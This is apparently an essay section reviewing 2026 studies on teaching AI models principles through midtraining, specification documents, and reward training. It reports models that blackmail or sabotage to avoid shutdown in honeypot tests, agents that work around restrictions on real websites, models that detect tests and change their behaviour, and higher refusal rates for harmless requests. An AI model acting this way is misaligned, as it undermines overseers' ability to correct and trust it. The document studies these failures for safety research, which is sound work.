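| Hypothesis | Documents alone | Cheese alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values affordability | 20% | 9% | 67% |
| Values American things | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Likes these cheeses, nothing more | 5% | 43% | 17% |
| No such preferences | 74% | 40% | 12% |

The figures are rounded. A preference for affordability and a preference for American things predict the conversations equally well, so the conversations can only rule out a character without preferences. The documents determine which of the two preferences is favoured. A neural network does not literally do this calculation, but the pattern matches what Li and colleagues found.

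The result fits the rule reading well, since a model that prefers an affordable painting because it prefers affordable cheese has applied a general value to a new kind of thing. But the documents discuss the value at length, and the closer they came to subjects like art, the less the model had to generalize. The models also only stated preferences and had no money to spend.

### An agent about to lose its job

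Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to action, in which a model works as a company's email agent. It learns from the emails that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Their specification for this test explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

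The fine-tuning conversations were single chat exchanges, with no tools or threat hidden in a pile of emails. Some included written reasoning. The table compares the rates of harmful action before training, after fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning, and after adding midtraining.

| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
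| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining made a large difference to the first model and a modest one to the second. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar rate. But when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on enough conversations with reasoning, its rate came close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods.

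The change of setting is demanding, but the specification already discusses self-preservation, which is the temptation in the test. Li and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model can carry a stated principle from chat to an agent's work, but much weaker evidence about situations that a specification's writers did not anticipate.

They also compared three specifications that shared five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, divided them into many more specific rules. The second gives the model values from which it could derive its own rules, while the third is meant to cover more cases. Both longer specifications reduced harmful actions compared with the plain rules.

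The difference between explanations and extra rules was clearest in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the plain rules, 12% with the longer list of rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that misuses a rule understands the wording well enough to argue from it, so it has either missed the rule's purpose or is reasoning toward a conclusion the rule forbids. Explanations could help in both cases, by making the purpose clearer or the misuse harder to justify.

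### Answers with reasons

Anthropic worked on the same problem in its own models after Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. They then averaged each version's rate of misconduct over three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

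The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new answers by giving Claude extra instructions about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant still refused to misbehave but discussed its values more often. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

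Another data set had none of these scenarios. In it, a user asks for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to bypass a safety check for a good cause, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The assistant faces no temptation itself and takes no action.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None of these sets | | 22% |
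| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice took one twenty-eighth of the data to match the best result from training on similar scenarios. It also did better on an automated audit for a broader range of misconduct. Training on similar scenarios improved the honeypot scores but not the audit scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations less like those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

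The 10,000 near copies of the test scenes did not work best, so success depended on more than how closely the training scenes resembled the test. The near copies may have failed because they didn't show which goal the agent was pursuing. An agent that declines to sabotage a rival system could be following a rule about that kind of system, a general habit of caution, or a commitment to honest dealing. A stated reason narrows the possibilities, much as the affordability documents did for the cheese.

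Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour. Their experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of teaching principles. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Leaving out this step raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. The prompts stayed the same, so the answers clearly mattered. But rewriting may have made the answers more careful, more honest and better argued, and any of these changes could have reduced misconduct.

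The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. To generate it, the researchers told Claude which fault worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for its own ends, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. A supporter of the recombination reading could add that changing "you should not get round the safety check" to "I should not get round the safety check" is a small substitution. The test also requires the model to notice the dilemma in its emails, but the main new element is who faces the dilemma.

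### Safety training without tools

Kutasov and colleagues also asked why Claude 4 had misbehaved. Nearly all its training in harmless behaviour had been ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI character might.

One experiment supports this explanation. Researchers took a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude, but much more often when it had another name, so its good conduct depended partly on the character's name.

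The researchers next took existing chat exercises, in which a user asks for something harmful, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. They also made the opening instructions more varied, but left the user's message unchanged. The honeypot scores still improved faster than with the original exercises. The mere presence of tools seems to have mattered much as the kind of scene did for the LIBERO robots.

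### Documents and stories about Claude

In further experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, written in the style of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the model only general chat training. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories were not about blackmail.

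The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller model, and that training increased it. A change is useless to a developer if the next stage of training removes it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found a less lasting effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Documents promoting compassion for animals gave the model an advantage, but training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples removed it. The later training in Anthropic's experiment was aimed at harmless behaviour, so it was much more likely to preserve the effect.

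A model could also learn to interpret and recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this because models that recalled more facts about the constitution also blackmailed less. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models differed mainly in how many documents they were trained on, and training on more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately.

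But they also found that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The difference remained after training on good answers about values, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that knows what Claude is supposed to value does not always describe those values as its own. However, a model's statements about itself are an unreliable guide to its actions, as the poor predictions in Camassa and Shiller's experiment showed.

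The best evidence on this point comes from another 2026 experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on which constitutional principles applied to a conversation. They did not train its behaviour in the conversations themselves. On a test of whether the model made things up, its rate of dishonesty fell from 25% to 7%. When the researchers suppressed the internal features that this training had added, the rate rose back to 22%.

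In this model, a representation of the principles appears to help cause the behaviour, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a real goal. This is relevant to the long-running dispute over whether a system that knows what people want will care about it. Training the model in how to talk about principles also changed what it did. The test covers only one kind of dishonesty and does not show whether the same features would have this effect if the model had a strong incentive to lie.

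### Fiction that changed little

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much weaker effect. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action in a fictional situation, the second on as many documents about AIs that choose a bad action, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

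On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. The differences shrank on questions from a textbook and mostly vanished in realistic chats, where the versions with good and bad documents scored similarly on all but two tests. The good documents led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones did so on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. In tests of agents, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

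Oddly, the model did at least as well as the untouched version on every chat test after training on either kind of document. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, whichever way the stories end. If so, part of the benefit in other studies could come from the topic rather than the principles. This objection doesn't apply to the cheese experiment, because its two sets of documents pushed the models towards different values.

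The OpenAI result contradicts the successes less than it might appear to. Its documents were about other AIs in invented situations and did not explain a specification for the model itself, and OpenAI did not follow them with fine-tuning in which the model practised the principles. Li and colleagues also found that documents without such practice fell far short. Kutasov and colleagues got a large reduction with documents and only general chat data, but that data came from Anthropic's normal training and included some examples of harmless behaviour. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own specification among the approaches it has yet to try.

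### Rewards for good traits

A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), used rewards instead of documents. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, humility about what one knows, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning, at about 5% of the total.

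The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. If the traits had made no difference, it would have done better on about half by chance. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the results are not independent, but the tasks and grading methods vary. A model that had only learned to score well with one grader, as the models trained on checkable constraints did, should not have improved on so many benchmarks.

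The researchers also restricted the trait training to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. When the training left out health and science instead, the model improved on health. This is closer to a held-out combination than most of the studies, because the trait is trained in one set of subjects and tested in another. But the two sets of subjects can share much besides the principle, such as a careful tone. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, so part of the improvement may be general caution.

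Prompts to play a harmful character affected the trait-trained model less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts to play helpful roles worked equally well on both. The trait-trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice, but in that test the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance might come from ordinary reinforcement learning and have little to do with the traits.

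In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

### Agents that dropped a restriction

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave a less optimistic assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

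Lindsey's statement is compatible with the experiments from May. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training can carry over to distant situations, but their first attempt did not. They also had reason to describe the methods that worked, while Lindsey's team investigates incidents and so sees many of the failures. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement without a rate, but it comes seven months later and draws on experience with stronger models. It should lower confidence that the successes on a few honeypots are typical.

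Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described failures on real websites. In most of them, Claude could not finish its task in the permitted way and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Such a task has a result to achieve and limits to respect. The agents continued to pursue the result skillfully but stopped respecting the limits, like the imaginary hospital robot taking its cup into the forbidden ward. Training on tasks usually rewards a finished result, which may explain why the agents kept pursuing it. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had delivered what the user wanted would have counted these runs as successes.

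It is less clear whether the agents understood the limits. An agent has to detect an obstacle to get around it, but it may treat the obstacle as a technical problem rather than a prohibition. Anthropic thinks clearer wording about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the cases. If so, the agents in those cases failed at least partly to interpret their instructions, and not only to pursue the goal properly. Vague tasks are common in ordinary work, so a model needs to do both reasonably well.

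### Models that suspect a test

A model may score well on a honeypot because it follows its principles, or because it recognised the scenario as a test and adjusted its behaviour to match what the testers seemed to want. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that they were tests.

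Reading a model's answers is not enough to detect this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

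That belief can affect behaviour. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude's reflections also suppressed 28 internal features linked to recognising a test, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The share of runs in which the model remarked on the test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. Suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways, so some of those 13 cases may have another cause. Even so, the model's earlier avoidance of blackmail had depended partly on its suspicion of a test, though it still didn't blackmail anyone in most runs after the features were suppressed.

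Another experiment raises a problem for the figures on midtraining. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen trained three open models on documents that described typical features of safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder names, but not how a model should behave. One model's rate of harmful actions in an agentic scenario like Li and colleagues' fell from 56.3% to 3.2%, about as large a reduction as Li and colleagues got by teaching principles. That model also refused more harmless requests, so it may have become more cautious in general. Another of the three had mixed results.

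Li and colleagues' documents discussed self-preservation at length, though they were not written to describe tests, and training on them may make a model better at recognizing scenarios that test for it. Test recognition could therefore explain part of the drop from 68% to 5% in their results. It explains the cheese result less well, because a question about furniture or fashion has no obviously safe answer. A model that recognized the test would still have needed the documents to determine which answer to give.

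A reader of the online version of *Model Spec Midtraining* raised a related worry. If a model already has a sense of its own identity when it is trained on the documents, it might conclude that its developers want to see certain traits and play along. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before a model has learned which assistant it is. That was true of the cheese models, but the email experiments started from finished assistants, to test whether the method would help them. Doing midtraining first makes playing along less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researcher conceded that a capable enough model might later work out that the documents were artificial.

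Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models sometimes behaved worse, reasoning that simulated actions do not matter. Claude 4 may be doing something similar when it treats a honeypot (a scenario designed to tempt it into misbehaving) as fiction. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse behaved than it is.

Building tests from real use can reduce the problem, and OpenAI included such a test in its midtraining study. The researchers selected ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception, removed the identifying details, and had each model write the next reply. Models trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad AIs. The good-AI models did clearly better in the blackmail scenario, a well-known artificial test that resembles the fiction in their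 training documents. The study did not control for awareness of being tested, so it cannot show whether these models recognized the scenario or had learned a principle that applies only to scenes like those in the documents.
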